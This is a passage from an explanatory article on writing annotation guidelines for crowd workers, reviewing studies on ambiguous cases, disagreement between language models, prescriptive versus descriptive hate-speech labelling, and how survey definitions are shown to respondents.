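A larger pilot finds more cases but gives the requester more comments to read. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) presents a tool for organising these comments. Workers first label a sample, and the software picks out items that may be confusing, for instance because workers labelled them differently. Other workers then judge whether each item is ambiguous. If they think it is, they write a rule to add to the instructions, such as one about toy birds in a task on bird pictures. If not, they turn the item into a test question with an explanation, which can later serve as a gold item for teaching new workers. The software groups the suggested rules by topic and shows the requester the largest groups first.

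Eleven students tried Sprout as requesters. They had 18 minutes to improve the instructions for each of two tasks, using Sprout for one and sorting the items by hand for the other. For a task on travel websites, the students using Sprout wrote instructions that were 51% longer (1,672 characters against 1,110) and had more examples (4.6 against 2.6). For a task on pictures of cars, the instructions were about the same length, but two experts judged that those written with Sprout covered more kinds of ambiguous item. On a scale from 1 to 5, one expert's ratings averaged 4.0 with Sprout and 2.8 without it, and the other's averaged 3.2 and 2.0.

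These differences could easily be due to chance, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.11, though Bragg and colleagues call them "weakly significant". On the travel task, where the instructions became longer, the experts ranked them no higher. The study also did not measure label accuracy, because each requester had her own idea of what should count as a car or a travel website.

Three workers examined each of the 300 car pictures for five cents a time, so their feedback cost only $45 before any platform fees. Most requesters preferred Sprout to sorting by hand, though about half said they would use both. One wanted to sort some items herself first so that the workers' ideas would not influence her own.

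Workers can also report problems with the instructions during the job. Manam and Quinn (2018), in *WingIt*, wrote 34 web-search tasks containing 65 deliberate ambiguities, such as a request for the release date of "Harry Potter" that did not specify which film. A worker who noticed a problem could either ask a question and suggest an answer, or edit the instructions. In some versions, she waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct her suggestion. In others, she carried on with her guess, which later workers saw as part of the instructions.

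| What workers could do | Correct answers: asking a question | Correct answers: editing the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the requester's decision | 63% | 64% |
| Carry on with their own guess | 41% | 40% |

Workers who had no way to raise a problem got 39% right, so letting workers guess made almost no difference. Manam and Quinn found that workers spotted most of the ambiguities but often chose the wrong answer, which misled later workers. The gain of more than 20 points depended on having a requester available to decide.

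That condition is hard to meet, because the researchers played the requester themselves, while a real one might be asleep when the questions arrive. Waiting also increased the median time per task from 136 seconds to 173, and a piece rate does not pay for the extra time. But editing the guidelines worked about as well as asking questions. This helps keep them short, because an edit can replace an unclear phrase, while a list of questions and answers grows with every problem.

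### Disagreement between language models

Language models can try out guidelines on thousands of items without using any workers' time. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had written guidelines for 29 labels describing what a tutor does, such as a particular teaching strategy. Six models from different companies applied an early version to 6,595 remarks by tutors, and the researchers calculated how much the models disagreed about each one:

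disagreement = −(sum over all labels of p × log₂ p) / log₂ (number of models)

Here p is the share of models that assigned a given label. The score is 0 if all six models assign the same label and 1 if they assign six different ones. A three-three split between two labels gives 0.39, and a five-one split gives 0.25.

For each of 12 labels, the researchers picked ten disputed remarks one at a time, choosing the remark that added the most rival labels not yet covered. They used the disagreement score to break ties. If they had picked by score alone, the remarks might all have involved the same confusion. The experts then labelled the 120 remarks and explained their choices, and another model rewrote the guidelines accordingly.

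He and colleagues compared this with other ways of revising the same early guidelines. They had the six models label 4,032 new remarks under each version and checked the combined results against the experts' labels.

| Method of revision | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | None | 53.4% |
| A model revises the guidelines alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts check a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
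| Experts answer a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed cases and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revise the guidelines themselves over six months | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

The model achieved nothing when it worked alone, and neither did the workers who carried on with their own guesses. It had access to the other models' disagreements but no information about which side the experts would take. Having the experts check the model's revisions helped little, even though each spent almost an hour on it. The experts seem to have been more useful when they decided particular cases.

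The comparison between three hours and 300 is less impressive than it looks, because the two experts had already finished the six months of work when they labelled the disputed cases. A newcomer without that experience might not do as well in three hours. The study also didn't have the experts label 120 random remarks for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones. Because models applied all the guidelines, the accuracy figures don't show whether human workers would read the new text or benefit from it.

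There is better evidence that disagreement points to hard cases. When three models labelled 825 earlier remarks, their majority label was less accurate the more they disagreed. But this method misses mistakes that all the models make, just as comparing workers misses mistakes that all the workers make. If all six models label a wolf as not a dog, the disagreement score is 0 and no expert sees the picture. To catch these mistakes, a requester also has to label some items on which there is no disagreement.

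### When examples mislead

Examples can also teach workers patterns that the requester did not intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) studied 14 datasets for testing language models, in which workers had written the questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of the workers' questions followed it. In a set of questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "for how much time" would have meant the same.

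When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns were much less common, which suggests that workers would not have used these phrases as often on their own. Showing more examples did not reliably solve the problem. In five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the examples, and those datasets had used relatively many examples.

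Workers who label existing items can't copy phrases from the examples into them, so evidence of such copying applies only indirectly to labelling. But the examples could still mislead them. If every example of a hateful post contains a slur, workers may start looking for slurs and miss a post that calls a religious group vermin in polite language. The requester can reduce this risk by including a hateful post without a slur and a harmless post with one.

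Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a large and varied pool of examples, which would keep the guidelines short for each reader. But if the examples contain rulings on borderline cases, one worker will learn that wolves count and another won't learn this. Random selection is better suited to examples that illustrate a rule stated elsewhere in the guidelines than to examples that are the only source of the rule.

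Obvious examples are less likely to mislead workers, but they help little with borderline cases. Pradhan and colleagues' randomly chosen examples did help on five of their six tasks, but a random choice from images like theirs would often include a borderline one.

### Choosing three cases out of six

A requester who has found more cases than she can use can rank them by how many wrong labels each one causes:

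wrong labels = number of items of that kind × current error rate on them

Suppose the car company has found six borderline cases but has room for only three as examples in its guidelines. It labels a random sample of its images to estimate how common each case is. Some cases appear too rarely in the sample to give a reliable error rate, so the company collects more images of those cases and has workers label them too.

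| Case | Images per 1,000 | Error rate | Wrong labels per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and foxes | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Statues and drawings | 40 | 55% | 22 |
| Dogs partly out of the frame | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Stuffed toys | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Small breeds | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Robot dogs | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The company keeps the first three, which account for 107 of about 118 wrong labels, or 91%. Choosing the three cases with the highest error rates (robot dogs, stuffed toys and wolves) would have covered only 67%, because robot dogs confuse nearly everyone but hardly ever appear.

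Adding an example may not correct all the wrong labels for that case. Workers may mislabel dogs at the edge of the frame because they overlook them, and then a ruling won't help much. If it would prevent fewer than about half of those 15 errors, stuffed toys might be a better third example. But workers may already apply the ruling on statues to stuffed toys, as they extended the ruling on robot dogs in the experiment. The company can find out by adding the first two rulings and measuring the error rates again. It may also want to give more weight to errors that could make a car hit a live animal.

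The tags worked so well that the company could probably do without pictures. "Wolves and foxes: yes. Statues and drawings: no. Any visible part of a dog: yes." is 15 words and takes about four seconds to read.

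## In a subjective task, should the guidelines decide the borderline cases at all?

The car company can decide on its own how to label wolves, because only the company knows what its car should avoid. Hateful posts are harder because workers have their own views about what counts as hateful, and a rule in the guidelines replaces those views with the requester's. Whether the requester should set such a rule depends mostly on what the labels are for.

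*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. In prescriptive labelling, the requester writes down one view of what is hateful and asks workers to apply it even if they disagree. A social media company needs such labels to train a filter that enforces its policy. In descriptive labelling, the requester asks workers for their own opinions and treats the answers as survey responses. A researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, and a rule on borderline cases would spoil the results.

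The two aims require very different amounts of text. Prescriptive guidelines would ideally settle every possible item, so they tend to grow. Röttger and colleagues mention that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Descriptive labelling may need only a question. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) suggests that a descriptive version of its example task could use a looser definition with only three of the original criteria.

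Some datasets mix the requester's rules with the workers' opinions. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found two that did not clearly fit either aim. One of these gave workers 11 detailed criteria, but they included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and each worker had to decide what was problematic. Nobody can separate the rules from the opinions once such labels are collected.

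### A short definition and a full set of rules

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the guidelines matter by randomly assigning 60 UK workers on Mechanical Turk to three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had a link to detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition. It required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

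| Group | Guidelines | Matching labels | Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no measurable difference. Workers in the control group agreed with each other no more than those in the descriptive group, and the two groups were split over broadly the same posts, so the control workers were probably relying on their own opinions too. Both groups' kappas are low because about two thirds of their labels would have matched by chance.

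Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, found a similar result with a definition that was hard to miss. They asked 56 internet users about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Twenty-five, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 throughout, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Skimming is therefore unlikely to explain why short definitions failed.

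The definition did change some answers. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, while those who did not wanted to ban 17.6%. In all but 18 of 500 cases, participants who saw the definition also gave the same answer about whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants had adjusted their opinions to fit the definition. But Twitter's definition is a prohibition that begins "You may not", so participants may simply have found it inconsistent to say that a tweet broke the rule and should stay up.

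Short definitions probably fail because they replace one vague word with another. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money". Twitter's rule forbids directly attacking people because of their national origin, and readers who find the sentence hateful will presumably also consider it a direct attack. Even the researchers, who knew the definitions well, reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled tweets themselves.

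Adding a few more lines to the guidelines may not be enough either. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for hate speech against women. Each worker first sorted 15 tweets into hate speech or not, and then sorted another 15 using five categories of hate speech, each with a description and two examples. Alpha for whether a tweet was hate speech at all was 0.149 in the first round and 0.161 in the second. One of the five categories was a catch-all for anything else the worker thought "ought to be tagged as hate speech". The experts who set the correct labels put 20 of the 50 hateful tweets in it, so for a large share of the hateful tweets, workers following the guidelines had to give an opinion.

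Detailed rules can therefore remove much of the disagreement that a short definition leaves, if people apply them. Most of the prescriptive group must have opened the link, or they would have labelled like the control group. They had good reason to open it, because they earned at least £16 an hour, could spread the reading over 200 posts, and were asked a question that made little sense without the criteria. Workers who were paid per post and had only 20 to label might not have opened it.

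The gain may also be unusually large because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one. Only the prescriptive group's instructions told workers to disregard their feelings, though that sentence is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The experiment measured agreement, not whether the workers applied the rules correctly.

### The case for detailed rules

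A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up. If its moderators follow their own opinions, two users can post the same sentence and only one of the posts will be removed. Two workers picked at random disagreed on 26% of the posts in the descriptive group, but on 6% under the detailed guidelines. These posts were difficult, but those are the ones where users are most likely to complain about unequal treatment.

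Rules also let the requester identify mistakes. Suppose the guidelines say that quoting a slur to condemn it is not hateful, and a worker labels such a post as hateful. Either she missed the rule or the rule is unclear, and the requester can address either problem. If the requester had asked for her opinion, the same label could be a sincere judgement or a misclick, and the requester could not tell which from the data.

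Röttger and colleagues add that written rules are open to criticism. Someone who thinks a policy treats her religion unfairly can point to the sentence she objects to, which she couldn't do if the policy were just the personal judgements of a few dozen anonymous workers.

Many workers also prefer to have rules. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other workers about how they label hate speech, and most put the requester's instructions ahead of their own views because they wanted to get paid. One called being subjective "a big no-no", since some requesters refuse to pay for answers they dislike. Another said she would normally message the requester if the instructions had as little detail as those in the first round. Hettiachchi and colleagues conclude that subjective tasks need detailed instructions, but warn that workers may skim instructions that take too long to read.

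### What the rules can hide

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue against forcing workers to agree. They reviewed 346 labelling papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that requesters wrongly treat disagreement as noise. In their view, agreement scores give requesters a reason to remove dissenting workers, and majority votes then discard the views of minorities. They also argue that workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own judgement and guess what the requester wants.

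In interviews, some Mechanical Turk workers described putting the guidelines ahead of their own judgment. One said that she did not always consider a post hate speech but that "you follow the rules". Another said, "I'm gonna do what my overlord's telling me to".

A requester who wants a policy applied has no reason to mind this, but the labels are misleading when somebody presents them as evidence of what people think. A paper could easily cite the prescriptive group's 94% match as proof that people agree about hate speech, although workers who gave their own opinions disagreed about the same posts.

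Rules for borderline cases may remove disagreement that reflects differences in people's values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Workers disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (43%), they differed only on whether the post was hateful or offensive.

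Workers who chose different labels had often relied on the same words. In 58% of the pairs with different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers had read the post but placed the boundary between labels differently. That is plausible, but the overlap does not show that they understood the guidelines the same way. If the guidelines did not make clear how "hateful" differs from "offensive", two people with identical values could still choose different labels.

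Munir and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of the decisions on whether comments were toxic. This supports their argument that it matters who does the judging, though the other 86% of decisions stayed the same. Their review sorts papers by theme and gives many examples of rules overriding minority views, but it does not estimate how often this happens. It also leaves out journals and most regional conferences.

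### Which disagreements are differences of value?

Defenders of rules can reply that much disagreement has nothing to do with values. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* points out that workers also misread guidelines and lose concentration. One worker interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues said his label could depend on his mood that day. If he would have answered differently the next morning, there is little reason to preserve his label.

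Harvey and colleagues recommend giving workers some of the same items again later. A repeated label probably reflects a settled view, or at least a settled reading of the guidelines, while a changed label may mean that the worker made a mistake or is undecided. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report this test, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

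Requesters can also look for patterns across workers. *ARGUS* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.40 among people who labelled whether online comments contained a story. It grouped the labellers by how well each pair agreed and found two distinct groups, which it took as evidence of two stable perspectives. Random slips would not normally produce such groups, but two consistent readings of an ambiguous instruction would. In that case, the requester should rewrite the instruction. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that some common assumptions about why workers disagree remain unexamined, even among researchers who value disagreement.

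A requester who asks workers for their opinions can still influence the result through her choice of workers. In the first round of the study on sexist tweets, right-leaning workers marked 41.5% of the tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers marked 28.9%. Workers' opinions may also come partly from earlier requesters' rules. One worker said that past tasks had "conditioned" her to expect real hate speech to contain something like a call to violence.

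Left-leaning workers in that study also matched the experts' labels more often than right-leaning workers did (70.3% compared with 62.6%). Hettiachchi and colleagues call this accuracy, but the experts had labelled 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful, so a worker who never marked a tweet as hate speech would have scored about 64%. Part of the gap may reflect how readily each group labelled tweets as hate speech.

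The objection that rules impose the requester's view is strongest when the requester writes them alone. Munir and colleagues want workers to help write the guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving marginalised people out when choosing which view to encode. Having members of the insulted group help write a rule about reclaimed slurs does not make the rule longer. Those members will not all agree, just as Chance and colleagues' participants did not, so somebody still has to decide what the rule says.

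### Designs between the two

A requester can settle some parts of a judgement in the guidelines and leave the rest to workers. For hate speech, she could list the protected groups, since workers cannot guess whether her policy covers refugees, and let them decide whether a post is hostile. This keeps the guidelines short, because a list of groups is brief, while rules about hostility tend to need exceptions. She should store the two answers separately, or her data will mix them, as the dataset with the problematic hashtags does.

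*Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes a prescriptive version of this idea. Workers record which rule in the guidelines fits the item, and the requester converts the rules into labels afterwards. If she later decides that a certain kind of post should count as hateful, she can change the conversion without paying anyone to relabel the posts. But the workers still have to know all the rules.

Another option is an "unsure" label. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students could mark a statement as unclear, because the researchers wanted automatic systems to recognise ambiguous text. One of the Mechanical Turk workers asked for a similar third category for a borderline tweet, and chose hate speech when he had to pick one of the two labels.

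People who disagree are not necessarily unsure. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), workers from five countries could answer "I don't know", but only about 5% of the labels on each post were "I don't know". These answers were more common on posts that divided workers from the same country, so they help to locate borderline cases, but they miss most of the disagreement, which is between people who have made up their minds. The share was lowest in the United States (2.7%), where the researchers suspect that highly experienced workers avoided the option. Workers who worry that their work will be rejected may well prefer to guess.

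Harvey and colleagues suggest a separate option for items that lack the necessary information, such as a reclaimed slur by an unknown author. The requester could then use the "unsure" labels to find posts that need another rule.

The requester can also let workers choose more than one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forcing a single choice loses information even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose half the workers think a post can only be hateful and the other half think it can only be harmless. Forced choices would split about 50–50, but they would also do so if all the workers found both labels reasonable and picked one at random. If workers can tick every label they find reasonable, each worker ticks one label in the first case and both in the second.

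Written reasons provide the most information because they can show whether a worker misread the post, missed a rule or disagreed with it. Munir and colleagues recommend collecting them, and cite work on posts from conflict zones in which disagreement about hate speech reached 71% and only discussion among local experts could resolve it. But the Mechanical Turk workers took about 15 seconds per tweet, and typing even one sentence could easily double that. Workers are also most tempted to use a chatbot for written answers.

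### How many labels does an item need?

Requesters can keep every worker's label instead of only the majority label, without lengthening the guidelines. The Gab Hate Corpus, one of the datasets that *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) uses, stores each label with an anonymous number for the worker. It has 27,665 posts and an average of 3.13 labels per post.

Three labels are too few to show how opinion divides on a single post. If 20% of people consider it hateful, three randomly chosen workers will all call it harmless about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With 20 workers, the chance that none of them calls it hateful falls to about 1%. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of workers per item, and cite a study that collected labels from 641 people for only 15 posts.

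It is also unclear how much the extra labels improve a trained model. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on the majority labels in HateXplain, a second on the proportions of workers who chose each label, and a third to predict each worker's label and average the predictions. On posts that had divided the workers, their accuracy was 57.9%, 57.7% and 54.5% respectively. But the second and third models, which used all the labels, were less overconfident. When wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, the second had an average confidence of 0.65 and the third 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the first. Accuracy is an odd measure here, because it counts only one label per post as correct, even when the workers' disagreement is the reason for keeping several.

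Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a scale from 1 to 5, which they expect to reduce disagreement. It may not, since participants rated the offensiveness of the German tweets on a six-point scale and their agreement was still below 0.3.

### One post under six designs

In this hypothetical example, 20 workers label the post about refugees living off "our money". The table shows the text each design needs for this post and an invented result.

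| Design | Text needed for this post | Words | What the dataset records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Refugees are a protected group. Claims that a protected group costs money are not hateful unless they also insult the group. | 21 | Not hateful |
| Descriptive, with every label kept | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 8 | Hateful: 9 workers; not hateful: 11 |
| Rule for the group, judgement for hostility | Refugees are a protected group. Decide for yourself whether the post is hostile to them. | 15 | Protected group: yes; hostile: 9 workers; not hostile: 11 |
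| "Unsure" label | Choose "unsure" if no rule settles the post. | 8 | Unsure, until the requester decides |
| Several labels per worker | Tick every label you find reasonable. | 6 | Only hateful: 6 workers; only not hateful: 6; both: 8 |
| Written reason | Explain your label in one sentence. | 6 | Not hateful, "complains about public spending"; hateful, "treats refugees as parasites" |

If the requester of the descriptive labels keeps only the majority label, her dataset will also record "not hateful". Anyone who downloads it later will be unable to tell whether that label came from an 11–9 vote or from a rule.

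The prescriptive text for one post is not much longer than the question about personal opinion, but it grows with every new kind of borderline case. Forty rulings of this length come to 840 words, which take three and a half minutes to read, while the question stays at eight words.

Descriptive labelling saves reading time but needs far more labels. At 15 seconds each, 20 labels for each of 1,000 posts take 83 hours of work, while three labels take 12.5. Even if the requester paid 50 workers to read the 840 words, that would add less than three hours. A requester who needs one policy applied would therefore save very little by leaving the rulings out, and she would still have to decide what to do with the posts her workers disagreed on.

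## How can a rule be shown when the worker needs it?

A requester with 40 rulings on hateful posts can show each ruling next to the posts it covers, instead of making every worker read all 40 before starting. The ruling on refugees would appear next to posts about refugees, so a worker who gets no such posts would not have to read it.

Showing a rule only when an item needs it can save a lot of unpaid time. In the earlier wage example, reading 5,000 words of guidelines before labelling 40 items cut a worker's pay from $12 an hour to $5.90. Suppose those guidelines contain 40 rules of 125 words each, and only eight of the items need a rule. Reading one rule for each of the eight takes about four minutes, or less if the same rule comes up twice, and the job then pays about $9.90 an hour.

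The saving is worthwhile only if each rule appears with the items it applies to and the worker reads it. Most of the evidence on this comes from survey research, because survey questions have borderline cases too.

### Does a floor lamp count as furniture?

US government surveys ask whether people have bought household furniture. The official definition includes bookcases and box springs but leaves out lamps. But to make sure everyone hears the same words, some survey organisations train interviewers to read the question exactly as written and to reply "whatever it means to you" if someone asks what furniture means.

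*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) tested whether people who hear the same words understand the same thing. Fifty-five Census Bureau interviewers telephoned 109 people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions about jobs, housing and purchases. Respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, using receipts, floor plans and job descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half the cases were straightforward, such as a receipt for an end table, and the rest were complicated, such as a receipt for a floor lamp, or a babysitter who works for several families (officially, she has one job).

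All the interviewers had studied the official definitions, but one group was not allowed to explain them. Some of the other groups could explain a definition only when a respondent asked, while the rest could do so whenever they thought a respondent needed it. Some of the groups that could explain had to read the definition aloud, and others could use their own words.

On straightforward cases, respondents were almost always right, whatever the interviewer did. On complicated cases, they were right 27% of the time when interviewers explained nothing, and 87% of the time when interviewers could explain in their own words whenever they saw fit. But the median interview grew from 3.4 to 11.5 minutes. The other three methods took between 7.4 and 7.8 minutes. Across the five groups, accuracy on complicated cases was about seven percentage points higher for each extra minute.

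Much of the extra time went on people who didn't need it. Interviewers and respondents used more than four times as many words on straightforward cases under the freest method as under the strictest one. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers explained only parts of the definition that were irrelevant to the problem, and respondents were right in just 33% of those cases. A rule shown beside an item is therefore of little use if it doesn't address the worker's problem with that item.

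Schober and colleagues considered writing the definitions into the questions instead, but this would make the survey longer even for people who would have answered correctly anyway. Long guidelines similarly add reading for workers who would have labelled correctly without them.

A requester shouldn't expect gains this large, because half the cases were deliberately complicated and all the questions concerned facts with an official answer. Schober and colleagues warn that explaining the terms of an opinion question might bias the answers, which would also be a risk in descriptive labelling.

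### People who don't know that they need help

Explaining a rule only on request would avoid most of the wasted time, but people often don't ask. Conrad and Schober, in *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, found that the respondents in this experiment who could get explanations asked for one in 47% of the complicated cases and got 62% of those cases right. They asked in only 16% of the straightforward cases, so they had some idea of when they needed help. But they still failed to ask in about half of the complicated cases, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that ordinary words might have unusual meanings.

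In a study of smoking that Conrad and Schober cite, respondents almost never asked what "smoking" or "cigarettes" meant, but a questionnaire afterwards indicated that they had misunderstood the key terms 49% of the time. Similarly, a worker who is sure that a wolf isn't a dog has no reason to ask, even if the guidelines count wolves as dogs.

A strong warning makes people look up more definitions, whether or not they need them. In a computer version of the experiment, respondents could click on a term to see its definition. Those told that this was optional clicked 23% of the time and got 49% of complicated cases right. Those told that they would probably make mistakes without the definitions clicked 81% of the time and got 79% right. Both groups clicked about as often on straightforward cases as on complicated ones. If only 2% of a worker's items are borderline, checking both kinds equally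 often means 49 unnecessary look-ups for every useful one.

Conrad and Schober also had the computer display the definition if a respondent did nothing for a set time. This raised accuracy on complicated cases only slightly, from 49% to 55% without the warning and from 79% to 83% with it. Most people had answered or clicked before the time ran out. This method also misses people who are confidently wrong, because they don't hesitate.

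Another experiment printed part of the definition under the question to hint that the term had a special meaning. When that part had nothing to do with the case, people clicked for the full definition in 43% of complicated cases, compared with 25% when they saw only the question. But they answered only 47% correctly, compared with 42%. Their response times suggest that many opened the definition without reading it, perhaps because most of it was irrelevant. Workers could easily do the same with a link from each item to a long manual.

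### Clicks, pop-ups and permanent text

People will do very little work to see a definition. Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, asked web users whether they ate more or less of various foods than they should. The surprising definitions were of ordinary words. "Vegetables", for instance, included French fries and potato chips. In the first experiment, only 14% of respondents opened any definition, and 89% of the requests were for technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid" rather than ordinary words.

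The second experiment used only fairly ordinary terms and compared three ways of opening a definition.

| What respondents had to do | Opened at least one definition |
|---|---|
| Move the mouse over the term | 36.5% |
| Click once | 8.9% |
| Click twice | 6.5% |

Telling respondents that surveys can use ordinary words in unexpected ways made no significant difference. The laboratory respondents had received a blunter warning, and they probably felt more obliged to follow it.

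Some of the pop-ups must have opened by accident as people moved the mouse to answer, but people seem to have read them, since answers to six of the eight questions depended on which of two definitions the pop-up contained. Conrad and colleagues did not measure accuracy, because only the respondent can say, for example, whether he eats fewer vegetables than he thinks he should.

Nearly two thirds of respondents saw no definition even when they only had to move the mouse. Peytchev, Conrad and colleagues (2010) later found in *Increasing Respondents' Use of Definitions in Web Surveys* that respondents consulted definitions more when the text was always visible than when they had to move the mouse to see it. This contradicted Conrad and colleagues' earlier suspicion that always showing the text would not help, because people like to control what they look at. The length of a definition did not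 affect how often respondents used it.

In the wheelchair experiment by Laux and colleagues, showing 73 words of rules beside every photograph clearly improved the labels. A requester with three or four short rules should probably leave them on the screen. If she has 40 rules, she has to choose which ones to show.

### Position, length and sound

Putting the rule before the question may also help. In an eye-tracking study for the US Department of Agriculture, *Optimal Placement of Instructions and Definitions in Survey Questionnaires* (Ridolfo and Biagas, 2021), people looked at a definition for a median of 4.7 seconds when it came before the question and 1.8 seconds when it came after. But the first figure comes from ten people and the second from five. The definitions also covered different subjects (shingles and hepatitis A), so some of the gap may have nothing to do with position. In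 an eye-tracking study of 108 people, Fuchs and Kunz found that position affected where people looked, but found only limited evidence that it changed their answers. Moving a rule above the question is easy, so a requester might as well do it, though it may not help much.

Length seems more important in a study of paid workers. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, surveyed 1,014 Mechanical Turk workers in 2018, paying them $1 for about ten minutes. Twelve questions, such as how many hours of television they had watched that week, came with definitions. Some workers saw each definition as a dense paragraph of the kind common in government surveys, while others saw a short list with the key words in bold. The television definition was 63 words long as a paragraph and 30 as a list. Other groups could play a recording instead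 of the text or in addition to it.

| Definition | Answers where the worker took long enough to read it | Answers where the worker played the whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 29% | – |
| Short list | 65% | – |
| Paragraph and recording of the same words | 53% | 29% |
| Short list and shorter recording | 78% | 35% |

The gap between 29% and 65% exaggerates how much more people read. Spiegelman and Conrad allowed 0.2 seconds per word, including the question. A worker who spent ten seconds on the television question would have had time for the list (8.6 seconds) but not for the paragraph (15.2 seconds). The list may have fitted into the time workers were willing to spend without making anyone slow down, and that is a good reason to write short rules.

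Workers also lost patience quickly. Of those who saw the paragraphs, 55% spent long enough on the first question but only 21% did on the second.

The researchers could not check how much television people had watched, so they measured whether answers moved in the direction the definition implied. For example, reported hours should fall if the definition excluded streaming. Compared with no definition, the paragraph moved answers by 0.09 standard deviations, the list by 0.13, and the list with a recording by 0.19. These effects are small, and the recordings that went with the lists lasted 11 seconds on average, which is a long time for a worker who labels an item every 30 seconds.

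### From survey questions to items

These survey results may not carry over to labelling. A survey designer knows in advance which definition each question needs, such as the definition of furniture for a question about furniture. But a program that shows the wolf rule beside pictures of wolves must first identify those pictures, and if it could do that reliably, there would be little need for the worker to label them.

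A program can display the rule on quoted slurs whenever a post contains a keyword from a list, but it will miss hateful posts written in polite language. A model could guess what kind of case each item is and display the rule for it, although workers might then trust the guess instead of examining the item.

The program could also show the rule in response to the worker's answer. When she says that a picture contains no dog, it could display the question "Is it a wolf or a fox? Those count." This takes about three seconds to read, and even a confident worker who would never have looked up the rule would see it. But the question would appear after every "no", so the requester could reasonably do this for only one or two of her most important rules.

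A worker may also see the same rule beside 200 items, while a survey respondent usually sees each definition once. By then she may know the rule by heart, and showing it again wastes only a little space. But she may also have stopped looking at that part of the screen and miss a new rule there. Workers also have more to lose from a wrong answer, so the percentages from web surveys are a poor guide to how many definitions they will open. Workers paid by the item, though, probably dislike extra clicks as much as survey respondents do.

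### Pop-up rules beside each label

Rothwell and colleagues, who ran the fake geography quiz, also compared two screens for a real labelling task, using the same instructions and sentences on both. Workers had to find the names of channels, genres, people and programmes in sentences about the media. One screen had a separate box for each of the four labels, with a pop-up next to it giving the rules and examples for that label. On the other, workers had to retype the sentence with the labels inserted as tags, and scroll back to the top to check the instructions.

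| | Boxes with pop-up rules | Retyping with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the entry quiz | 11.1% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy of final labels | 92% | 89% |
| Average time per sentence | 27 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Time to finish the whole job | 143 minutes | 228 minutes |
| Workers' rating of the job (out of 5) | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Number of workers | 16 | 10 |

The final labels from the two screens were almost equally accurate, probably because the quiz had kept out people who could not manage the harder screen. The better screen mainly helped more people pass the quiz, so the job finished sooner. Rothwell and colleagues expect that the gap in accuracy would have been much larger without a quiz. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

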